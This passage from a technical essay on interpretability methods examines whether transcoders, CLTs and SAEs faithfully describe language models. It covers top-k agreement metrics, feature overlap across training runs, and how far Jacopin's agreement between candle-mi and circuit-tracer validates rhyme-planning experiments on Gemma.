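| Any inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions | – | always the same as the original |
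| *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 1.5, *d* = −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* = *c* = 1, *b* = *d* = −1, with the XOR results set to zero between the layers | 0 | 1 |
| Same inputs, with one XOR result raised by 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

One reader of the Boolean study suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. For this version, fractions between them would not reveal the difference in mechanism, and only some inputs outside that range would. A different mechanism can therefore pass a test on new inputs that are too similar to the original ones. The authors also pointed out that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new inputs. That is reasonable for predicting outputs, but less so for editing a model, because editing a step the model does not use may have no effect.

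Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for failures more systematically. For each sentence, they define a region of activations that includes those from slightly reworded versions, then calculate a guaranteed upper limit on how much the transcoder's output can differ from the MLP's in that region. For GPT-2, both this limit and the largest difference they found generally rise in later layers, so the increase is not just due to a loose calculation. Training an SAE on such regions reduced its limit by about 90% at one layer.

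This test still compares only outputs, so a transcoder that computes them differently from the original model could pass it within the region. A change in the active features after rewording is also ambiguous, because the original model may process the new wording differently too. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

**Interventions on intermediate steps.** Setting the XOR results to zero reveals the CLT's shortcut, because only the original model's output depends on them. But the Boolean model stores each result in its own coordinate, so its designers knew what to remove. In a language model, researchers first have to find the intermediate result, often with the kind of decomposition they are trying to test.

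Cutting the link between two layers can also give a misleading answer. This proposed test is meant to distinguish a genuine second step from a layer that only strengthens an existing feature. But a later layer may strengthen a feature because it detects what the earlier layer wrote. Cutting the link would then change the output, even though a single cross-layer feature might be a fair summary.

Interventions must also cover more than one component at a time, because a step in the computation may have a backup. The harmful combinations Bushnaq and colleagues found in longer searches consisted only of supposedly unneeded components. They argue that such components are slightly involved in the computation, but that a much shorter description usually justifies leaving them out. On this view, faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a result depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for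 harmful combinations.

Comparing the Jacobians of the two second layers, each with respect to its own input, also reveals the shortcut, and it doesn't require knowing what the intermediate result means. Comparing the Jacobians of the whole models, from inputs to final answer, would not reveal it, because the two functions are identical for all inputs between −1 and 1. The layer-level comparison covers only small changes around the inputs tested.

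Even a perfect match at every input does not guarantee the same mechanism. A transcoder with a skip connection could compute the absolute value as

$$|x| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

This version has the same output as the original two-neuron version, and the same derivative wherever the derivative exists, but it has only one ReLU feature. Whether it is a different mechanism or the same one written differently is partly a matter of definition. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same doubt about language models, where they think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms.

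## Agreement on the most active features

Top-*k* agreement measures how much the *k* most active features overlap when two programs, or two separately trained decompositions, process the same input. It compares two lists of features, whereas reconstruction error, KL and the intervention tests compare a decomposition with the original model. Jacopin's "90/90" is a top-*k* agreement score.

### Four ways to count a match

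*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) defines two measures of agreement for a related problem, comparing methods that rank the inputs behind a model's prediction. Both measures compare two methods' lists of the top *k* features. Feature agreement is the share of the *k* features that appear on both lists, in any order. Rank agreement is the share that appear in the same position on both lists.

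Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features on the two lists together. If *m* features are on both lists, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{m}{k} \qquad \text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{m}{2k - m}$$

The two formulas give the same information on different scales. If two sets of ten features have nine in common, the first formula gives 0.9 and the second gives 9/11, or about 0.82.

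Overlap can also be weighted by activation. Let *a_i* be the activation of feature *i* on the first list, or zero if it isn't there, and *b_i* the same for the second list:

$$\text{weighted overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Suppose the eleven strongest features on a token have activations of about 20, 12, 9, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. The table compares the first program's top ten with three possible lists from a second program:

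| Second program's list | Same rank | Same set | Jaccard | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth features trade places | 8/10 | 10/10 | 1 | 1 |
| Eleventh feature replaces the tenth | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Strongest feature is missing | 0/10 | 9/10 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Feature agreement and Jaccard overlap give the same score whether the tenth feature is replaced by an almost equally active one, which is harmless, or the strongest feature is lost, which is a serious bug. Weighted overlap distinguishes the two cases. Rank agreement does too, but it also penalises harmless changes of order and tends to be low for long lists. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as *k* grew.

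### Near-ties and cut-offs

Two correct programs can produce different lists because computers round numbers. On Gemma 2 2B, each pre-activation is a sum of 2,304 products, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Suppose features P and Q compete for tenth place:

| | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 2.000003 | 2.000001 | P |
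| Second program | 2.000001 | 2.000002 | Q |

The programs score only 9 out of 10, even though they differ by at most one part in a million on either feature, which is within the maximum relative error Jacopin reports.

Something like this probably happened in a test that candle-mi's *Validation Scripts and Reference Data* describes. A Rust program and a Python program ran the same SAE on the last token of "The capital of France is". The first nine features agreed, but the tenth was number 6320 in one program and number 688 in the other. The documentation doesn't give their activations, but the reconstruction errors were 6.912613 and 6.912656, so the disagreement hardly mattered. Each program had computed the SAE's input itself, and the lengths of the two inputs differed by 0.02%, far more than in the example with P and Q.

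Lower precision makes ties more common. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 values from 2 up to 4, so two features can easily have exactly the same activation. Their order then depends on the sorting routine.

When two features swap places in the list of most active features, the reconstruction doesn't change if both stay active. The cut-offs inside an SAE can have larger effects, because a tiny difference can switch a feature on or off. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.5000001 gives an activation of 0.5000001, while 0.4999999 gives zero. A plain ReLU has no such jump, because activations just above its threshold of zero are close to zero.

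In a TopK SAE, one feature can switch on only if another switches off. If features P and Q are nearly tied for the last place, one program can add 2 units of P's decoder vector while the other adds 2 units of Q's. If these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the two reconstructions differ by a vector of length about 2.8, even though the activations differed by only about 0.000002.

The two cut-offs differ in the same way under larger disturbances. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained with random noise in their pre-activations. The noise could change which features a TopK SAE selected but not how many, whereas the number selected with JumpReLU fell as low as 122 against a target of 256.

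Programs can also apply different cut-offs on purpose. BatchTopK's cut-off depends on the other tokens in the batch, so after training a program may use a fixed threshold instead. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) made a similar change to a TopK SAE with 64 active features, and the SAE's explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511. Two programs with different cut-offs can therefore disagree about weak features even if neither has a bug.

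### Choosing *k* and checking the tail

A top-10 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many features are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this number two-thirds of the way through several models. It averaged 7 and 9 per layer in two open CLTs, and between 41 and 154 in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

If a layer has only seven active features, a top-10 list has to include three inactive ones or stop early. Inactive features all tie at zero, so their order depends only on the software. When slightly more than ten features are active, high agreement is almost guaranteed. The SAE in the "capital of France" test had 14 active features. Any two lists of ten drawn from those 14 share at least six, and two random lists share about seven on average. With 154 active features, two random lists would usually share one feature or none. The score of 9 is therefore weaker evidence than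 it seems, and the matching reconstruction errors are more convincing.

When many features are active, a list of the most active ones can leave out much of the reconstruction. Suppose 100 features are active, ten with an activation of 5 and ninety with an activation of 1, and their decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The weak features contribute 90 of the 340 units of squared length in the reconstruction, or 26%. A faulty program that set them all to zero would still score 10 out of 10. Comparing the number of active features, as a test in *candle-mi 0.1.12* does, would catch this fault but not wrong nonzero activations among the weak features.

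A weakly active feature can also matter more than its rank suggests. If decoder vectors differ in length, a feature with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 6 adds a larger vector to the reconstruction than one with an activation of 5 and a decoder vector of length 1. A weak feature may also act in a direction to which the output is very sensitive, or be the one a researcher is looking for. Jacopin's search for features that anticipate a rhyme covered every active feature, so that a top-*k* limit wouldn't exclude weak ones.

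### Perfect agreement with a useless reconstruction

Top-*k* agreement depends only on the encoder. Setting every decoder vector to zero would not change which features either program lists, but it would reduce the reconstruction to its constant term, leaving at least 100% of the variance unexplained.

Even with an intact decoder, the score gives no information about how good the reconstruction is. The original model may supply the encoder's input, but the comparison doesn't use the model's MLP outputs or next-token distribution.

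### Matching features by direction

Comparing feature numbers makes sense only when both programs load the same weights. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 6320 in one SAE is usually unrelated to feature 6320 in another that was trained separately. Before comparing separately trained SAEs, researchers have to match their features by the directions of their vectors.

Paulo and Belrose match features between two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and its cosine similarity with that partner is at least 0.7 in each.

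A simpler method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour and allows several features to have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose found that this left the shared fraction essentially unchanged.

After matching, a researcher could translate one SAE's top-*k* list into the other's numbering and compare the two lists as before. Studies of random seeds usually report the fraction of the whole dictionary that the SAEs share instead. That fraction doesn't measure agreement on the most active features, because a feature can have a close match in the other SAE without being active on the same tokens.

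### Agreement across random seeds

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on an MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs in the comparison, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

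Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of dictionary size over a wider range. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run:

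| Dictionary size | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. The last column counts how often features were active. With the smallest dictionary, about 19 of the 64 features active on a typical token had a match in the other run, and with the largest, about nine did. At most sizes, more than half of the shared features were close copies of individual MLP neurons.

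These low numbers depend partly on the training method. At 262,000 features, JumpReLU transcoders from a different training program shared 67,000, more than three times as many as the transcoders in the table. The activation function is not the only reason for the difference. TopK transcoders from the second program shared 28,000, but only about 83,000 of their features were active on a sample of some 200,000 tokens, compared with 202,000 for JumpReLU. Shared features therefore made up about a third of those in use for both types, compared with 8% for the TopK transcoders of this size in the table.

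Overlap can also be misleadingly high when two runs start from the same weights. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of features that did not copy a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, and some had hardly moved. Two runs with the same starting weights could therefore share features that neither had really learned. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier comparison of Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

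The same problem may affect a more recent study of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the one trained on 500 million in loss recovered, but the two shared only 2.2% of their features. At 50 million tokens, the overlap was 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, the overlap rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range.

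Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same feature number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs began training with the same weights, so SAEs trained with different seeds might share even fewer features.

Their results also show why the similarity threshold is necessary. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings paired 66.6% of BatchTopK features with the same partner, even though few were similar enough to count as shared. Partners with low similarity can have unrelated meanings. In one ReLU pair, the first feature responded to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting.

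### What low overlap implies when both reconstruct well

If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well but share few features, reconstruction error cannot show which of them, if either, contains the model's own features. Such cases are common because error and KL vary much less between training runs than individual features do. Braun and colleagues report that their training runs were robust to the seed, even though the SAEs they trained only on KL learned quite different features. A measured error or KL will therefore probably be similar in another run, but a claim that the model has a particular feature needs a separate check.

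Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same features as the data grows, if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Overlap can therefore be low because there was too little data, because training stopped at different local optima, or because several dictionaries are equally good.

Some differences between dictionaries reflect only how finely each one divides a concept. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for days of the week and another has seven perpendicular features, one for each day. If the general feature points along the sum of the seven, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√7, or about 0.38. That is too low for any of them to count as shared, although the two SAEs represent much the same information.

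In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, unstable features, those that did not recur across runs, mattered little for either reconstruction or prediction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which recurred in nearly every run. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and the next-token loss still rose much less. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, so many unstable features seem to detect spelling rather than meaning.

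This conclusion may not extend to larger dictionaries. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoders, features without a match accounted for 86% of all activations. Counting activations doesn't show how much each one contributes, but such a large share is hard to dismiss as unimportant.

Good reconstruction also doesn't require low overlap between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built a new SAE from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, a feature that recurs can still be wrong. When L0 is too low, the training objective rewards mixing correlated features, so runs with different seeds can all learn the same wrong features.

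## What agreement with a reference implementation shows

A researcher who writes a new program for running a decomposition usually checks it against an existing one, the reference implementation. Agreement between the two is evidence about the new program, not about the decomposition. Jacopin's 2026 paper illustrates the difference, because it reports near-perfect agreement and also corrects a mistake that this kind of agreement cannot detect.

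### What Jacopin compared

Jacopin checked a Rust program for running cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) against the Python program circuit-tracer. The programs agreed on all 90 features in the top-10 lists, with a maximum relative error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The lists depend only on the encoder, and the relative error almost certainly does too, but Jacopin's reproducibility statement presents the result as a validation of both the encoder and the decoder.

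The 90 features are probably nine lists of ten. The documentation of candle-mi, which Jacopin developed from an earlier program called plip-rs, places the check at layers 0, 12 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Newer tests that follow the same method use three input vectors at each of three layers, and compare the features' numbers and activations. The relative error is therefore presumably the largest value, over all the listed features, of

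$$\frac{|a_{\text{Rust}} - a_{\text{Python}}|}{|a_{\text{Python}}|}$$

where *a* is a feature's activation. An error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is about ten times the relative spacing of 32-bit numbers, which is a normal amount of rounding error.

Reconstruction error measures the difference between the CLT and Gemma, so it can be much larger than the error between two programs running the same CLT, even when both figures are correct. At layer 25 it is at least 33% of the target's length, more than 250,000 times the relative error between the programs.

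Nine lists are also weaker evidence than 90 separate tests would be, because the ten features on a list share one input and one encoder matrix. If a fault affected a random share of inputs, nine successes would rule out only shares above 28% (with 95% confidence), whereas 90 independent successes would rule out shares above 3%. One list is enough to detect a fault that affects every input, such as a transposed matrix.

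The check may not have run circuit-tracer itself. The paper and an early candle-mi roadmap name circuit-tracer as the reference, but the later documentation attributes the same result to a Python script in plip-rs, without specifying whether the script runs circuit-tracer or only repeats its encoder formula. Repeating the formula would still test the Rust arithmetic, but not whether the two full programs load and use the CLT in the same way.

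### The rhyme experiments

Jacopin's main experiments test which token position determines a model's rhyme. In one prompt for Gemma 2 2B, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth is missing its last word. Jacopin suppresses two features for words ending in "-out" and injects a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" is about 0.00000005 when the intervention is at any position except the last, where it is 0.457.

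Jacopin repeated this with four prompts and 34 alternative rhymes. The injected word's probability peaked at the last position in 95 of the 136 combinations, or 70%. However, its highest probability was below one in a million in 98 combinations and reached 10% in only nine.

The main experiments do not use the encoder, because Jacopin chose the features by their decoder vectors and set the injection strength by hand. The 90 matching features therefore validate code that these experiments never run. The experiments depend on the program loading the right decoder vectors, adding them at the right layers and positions, and running the rest of the model correctly.

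Agreement with a reference implementation also doesn't rule out mistakes in how a paper summarises its results. For a larger CLT with 2.5 million features, the main text reports that 71% of combinations peaked at the last position, but the appendix reports 164 of 264, or 62%.

### Which KL the 0.070 could be

Of the three validation numbers, only the KL of 0.070 involves injection, so it could be the most relevant to the rhyme experiments. But Jacopin does not say which two distributions it compares, so it could be either an effect KL or an implementation KL.

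The rhyme results rule out one reading. If an injection raises a word's probability from almost zero to *q*, the probability of all other words together falls from almost 1 to 1 − *q*. Treating those words as a single outcome can only lower the KL, so

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{inj}}) \geq -\ln(1 - q)$$

For the "around" example, *q* is 0.457 and the effect KL at the last position is at least 0.61 nats. With an effect KL of 0.070, a word whose probability was negligible before the injection could reach at most 6.8%. The 0.070 figure could still come from a weaker injection or an average over many positions. An injection at the last token leaves every earlier prediction unchanged, so averaging over the whole prompt would lower the KL a lot.

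Jacopin uses KL to measure effects elsewhere in the paper. In an experiment on factual recall, replacing activations in Llama 3.2 1B gave an average KL of 0.438 when the predicted token changed and 0.005 when it did not. This favours reading the 0.070 as the size of an effect. But the 0.070 appears in a sentence about validating the program, which suggests a comparison between programs.

If the 0.070 came from a difference between programs, it would be surprisingly large next to an activation error of about one in a million, but not impossible. The software change that moved one of Jacopin's probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687 corresponds to a KL of at least 0.020 nats, if we again treat all other words as one outcome.

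The programs may also inject features differently. According to candle-mi's roadmap, it can add a feature's decoder vectors at all later layers while the model runs, so the MLPs' outputs can change too, whereas circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default. The KL between two correct programs could therefore be well above zero.

The 0.070 figure is therefore hard to use as evidence for either the software or the CLT. To make it informative, Jacopin would need to specify the two distributions, the injection strength and the positions averaged over.

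### The July 2026 correction

In a July 2026 note, Jacopin corrects the hook-point mistake that reconstructing the MLP outputs had exposed. An exploratory analysis of which rhyme features are active without injection had read the residual stream after the MLP instead of before it.

A test like the one with 90 matching features cannot detect this mistake, because the test supplies the input vector. If that vector comes from the wrong place, two correct encoders produce the same irrelevant list of features. The documentation did not prevent the mistake either, although the description of the CLT module in a May 2026 version of candle-mi already gave the correct input, the residual stream between attention and the MLP.

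Reconstruction can detect the mistake because its target comes from the original model. A CLT is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, and there is no reason to expect it to do so from a different vector. The same test can detect errors in the weights, the encoder, the decoder or the hook point, since any of these is likely to make the prediction worse.

According to the note, the causal results do not depend on the mistake. This seems right, because the measured probabilities would be the same whatever input the encoder had received. But the interpretation changes, because the three rhyme features that had wrongly seemed active are no longer evidence that the model was already using them to plan a rhyme.

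The note also mentions a "reference implementation" without naming it. The paper's reproducibility statement uses that phrase for circuit-tracer, but in the note it probably refers to Jacopin's own code, because the candle-mi programs that reproduce the rhyme and attention experiments have the same names as the commands in the paper's appendix. The difference matters because a mistake in Jacopin's analysis affects only that analysis, while a mistake in circuit-tracer could affect anyone who uses it to build graphs.

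### The tests in candle-mi

Several tests of candle-mi are documented in more detail than the original 90-feature check. They vary in how much of the calculation they cover:

| Test | Source of the input | Parts tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, Gemma 2 2B | Stored vectors | Encoder | All nine cases pass, with activations within 0.000042 |
| CLT, Gemma 2 2B | Each program runs the model | Model and encoder | Same top feature in eight of eight cases, within 5% |
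| SAE, Gemma 2 2B | Each program runs the model | Model, encoder and decoder | Nine of ten top features, with the largest activation differing by 0.003 |

A similar test in candle-mi covers nine cases for Llama 3.2 1B. It loads an input vector from a file, runs the Rust encoder but not the decoder, and compares the result with stored values from Python. The number of active features must match, the top ten must appear in the same order, and each activation must be within 0.0001 of the stored value. Both programs run on the CPU with 32-bit numbers, which removes differences between processors.

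The tolerance is an absolute difference, so it is stricter for large activations than for small ones. It allows an error of about two parts in a million for an activation of 44, but 1% for an activation of 0.01. This is reasonable for a top-10 list, where activations tend to be large, but it would be a loose test of weak features.

Agreement is looser when each program runs the model itself. The strongest feature in the SAE test has an activation of 44.0694 in Rust and 44.0724 in Python. The difference of 0.003 is small but 30 times the tolerance in the transcoder tests. The CLT test accepts differences of up to 5%. These tests are still more informative about an actual experiment because they include the steps from text to activation, which tests on stored vectors omit.

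### Agreement on a large error

The prompt in the SAE test, "The capital of France is", becomes six tokens, including a marker for the start of the text. The two programs' reconstruction errors, 6.912613 and 6.912656, differ by about six parts in a million. This shows that the programs agree, but it does not show that the SAE reconstructs well.

The Python script averages the squared error over all six tokens and all 2,304 coordinates. Multiplying by the number of coordinates gives the average squared error per token:

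$$6.9127 \times 2{,}304 \approx 15{,}927$$

The stored results also include the length of the last token's activation, 61.8, and of its reconstruction, 59.7. The error at this token would be largest if the two vectors pointed in opposite directions. Its squared length would then be

$$(61.8 + 59.7)^2 \approx 14{,}780$$

Even this worst case is below the average, so other tokens must have larger errors. The squared errors of all six tokens total about 95,560, which leaves at least 80,780 for the other five. The root-mean-square length of those five errors is therefore at least 127, about twice the length of the last token's activation.

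The last token's error is probably much smaller than the worst case. The file stores the first ten coordinates of the token's activation and of its reconstruction. The mean squared difference between them is 0.050, less than a hundredth of the average over all tokens. Ten coordinates are a small sample, but if the rest are similar, the squared error at this token is about 3% of the activation's squared length.

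One token could cause almost all of the error. The start-of-text marker is the most likely candidate, because in many models the first token's activation has an unusually large norm. An error of about 309 at that token alone would account for the whole average. A very poor reconstruction of the marker may matter little to someone studying ordinary words, but the average combines the marker's error with the errors on those words.

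The file also doesn't show whether 6.91 is large compared with the activations, because it gives the activation's length only for the last token. Calculating the normalised squared error or FVU would require all six activations. The two programs' outputs could match to six decimal places whether the error was 1% or 100% of the variance.

The last token also has unusually few active features. It has 14, while the average L0 in the SAE's file name is 105. A top-10 list would cover a much smaller share of the active features on a more typical token.

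### From matching programs to a faithful decomposition

Inferring how Gemma works from matching features requires several further assumptions, each of which can be false even when the top-10 lists match.

The reference has to be correct, or at least unlikely to share the new program's mistakes. Suppose a new program has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If an independently written reference would share that mistake one time in 20, agreement lowers the chance of a mistake to about 0.6%. If the reference relies on the same assumptions and would share it half the time, agreement lowers the chance only to about 5%.

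Some of the references for candle-mi are not fully independent. A comment in the Python script for the SAE test describes its encoder as matching candle-mi's "exactly". Both encoders skip subtracting the decoder's constant term from the input, a step that some SAEs need. This is correct for the Gemma Scope SAE in the test, but with an SAE that needs the step, both programs would produce the same wrong features. The script for the Gemma transcoders arranges the encoder matrix the same way as circuit-tracer, so it would inherit any mistake in that arrangement.

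The code that the test doesn't cover also has to work. For example, the Llama transcoders have a skip connection, and a program that omitted it would pass all nine encoder cases but reconstruct the output incorrectly.

CLT decoders offer more opportunities for error because each feature has a separate vector for its own layer and every later one. In the file format that candle-mi reads, these vectors are numbered from the feature's own layer, starting at zero. For a feature at layer 10, the vector for layer 12 is number 2. A program that used number 3 would inject the vector meant for layer 13 and would report no error, because both vectors have the same length.

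The experiment must also use the right hook points, which Jacopin's exploratory analysis did not. Gemma 2 makes this harder than usual because it normalises both the input and the output of each MLP. A program could read the input before or after the first normalisation, and compare the reconstruction with the output before or after the second. If two programs use the same wrong hook points, their results will agree.

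A validation can use a different numerical precision from the experiment. Jacopin lists the language models as running in bfloat16. Two positive bfloat16 numbers are either equal or at least about 0.4% apart, so a maximum error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ means the programs compared activations at higher precision. The check therefore does not show how closely the programs would agree if both ran the whole model in 16 bits.

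Small numerical differences can also change reported results. plip-rs and candle-mi both generated 15 couplets with Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the most probable token at each step. Without any intervention, ten couplets rhymed in plip-rs and nine in candle-mi. One program reuses stored results from earlier tokens while the other recomputes them, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. The extra rhyme could be due to rounding or to another difference in the code.

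A difference of one couplet matters here because the effects under study are just as small. Both programs also tested ways of feeding rhyme features back into the model, and each achieved a best result of 11 couplets, but with different methods. According to the release page for a July 2026 version of candle-mi, its recomputation improves the result by two couplets, compared with one when a program reuses stored results. Since both programs reach the same total, the larger improvement comes entirely from the lower starting point.

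The inputs in the validation should also resemble those in the experiment. The stored vectors in candle-mi are labelled by random seed, which suggests that they are random numbers rather than activations from text. Random vectors test matrix multiplication well because they involve every coordinate, but they do not test how the program splits text into tokens, runs the model or handles activations with very large norms.

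The test also checks only layers 0, 12 and 25, although the Gemma transcoders use a list of 26 files, one for each layer. A wrong file for layer 7, for example, would go unnoticed. Testing every layer with one vector would catch this kind of error and would take 26 cases instead of nine.

If all of these assumptions hold, the new program gives the right numbers for the CLT. But comparing two programs can't show whether the CLT reconstructs Gemma's MLP outputs well, preserves Gemma's predictions, or reaches them by the same steps as Gemma.

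### Checks in order

A sensible order is to test the software first, then how well the decomposition fits the model's activations and outputs, and finally whether it describes the model's mechanism. Each check supports a limited claim:

| Check | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Run both encoders on stored vectors from every layer | The programs compute the same features from the same input |
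| Run both decoders on the same features, including constants and skip connections | The programs compute the same reconstruction |
| Start both programs from text, at the experiment's precision, and compare their outputs with and without injection | The programs would give the same experimental results |
| Reconstruct the original model's MLP outputs on ordinary text, and report FVU and L0 for each layer | The hook points are right, and the features capture the stated share of the variance |
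| Substitute the reconstructions, first in one layer and then in all layers, and report KL and the increase in loss | The decomposition preserves the model's outputs to the stated degree on similar text |
| Predict the effects of new interventions and compare them with the original model's responses | The decomposition captures the model's mechanism within the range of interventions tested |
| Repeat the analysis with another random seed or a method that uses no decomposition | The finding does not depend on one particular dictionary |

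Researchers with time for only one of these checks should usually reconstruct the MLP outputs. The cosine similarity of 0.945 that Jacopin found at layer 25 would be almost impossible to get by chance in 2,304 dimensions. A result like this makes a serious mistake in the hook point, encoder or decoder unlikely, at least at the layer tested. This check also doesn't require a second program.

Comparing programs is still worthwhile because it is much more sensitive to small faults than looking at the FVU alone. Suppose a bug removes a few weak features and raises the FVU from 27% to 28%. A researcher who saw only the 28% would have no reason to suspect a problem, but comparing the results with a second program's would reveal the missing features immediately.

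The order also helps locate a problem. If two programs give different outputs after an injection but their encoders and decoders match, the difference must come from the model code or from how they inject the feature. If the programs match throughout but the reconstruction is poor, the likely causes are the hook point, the weights or the CLT itself.

The last check can be especially informative because errors in a decomposition cannot affect a method that doesn't use one. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyme planning with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and activation patching (replacing activations with those from another run). It tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at more than ten sizes. Information about the coming rhyme was present at the end of the previous line in all three families, but only Gemma 3 27B causally relied on it at that position.

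This does not contradict Jacopin's measurements, which come from different models and show an effect at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. But it makes it less likely that small models generally choose a rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does according to Anthropic's researchers. A perfect match between Jacopin's program and circuit-tracer could not have provided evidence about this.
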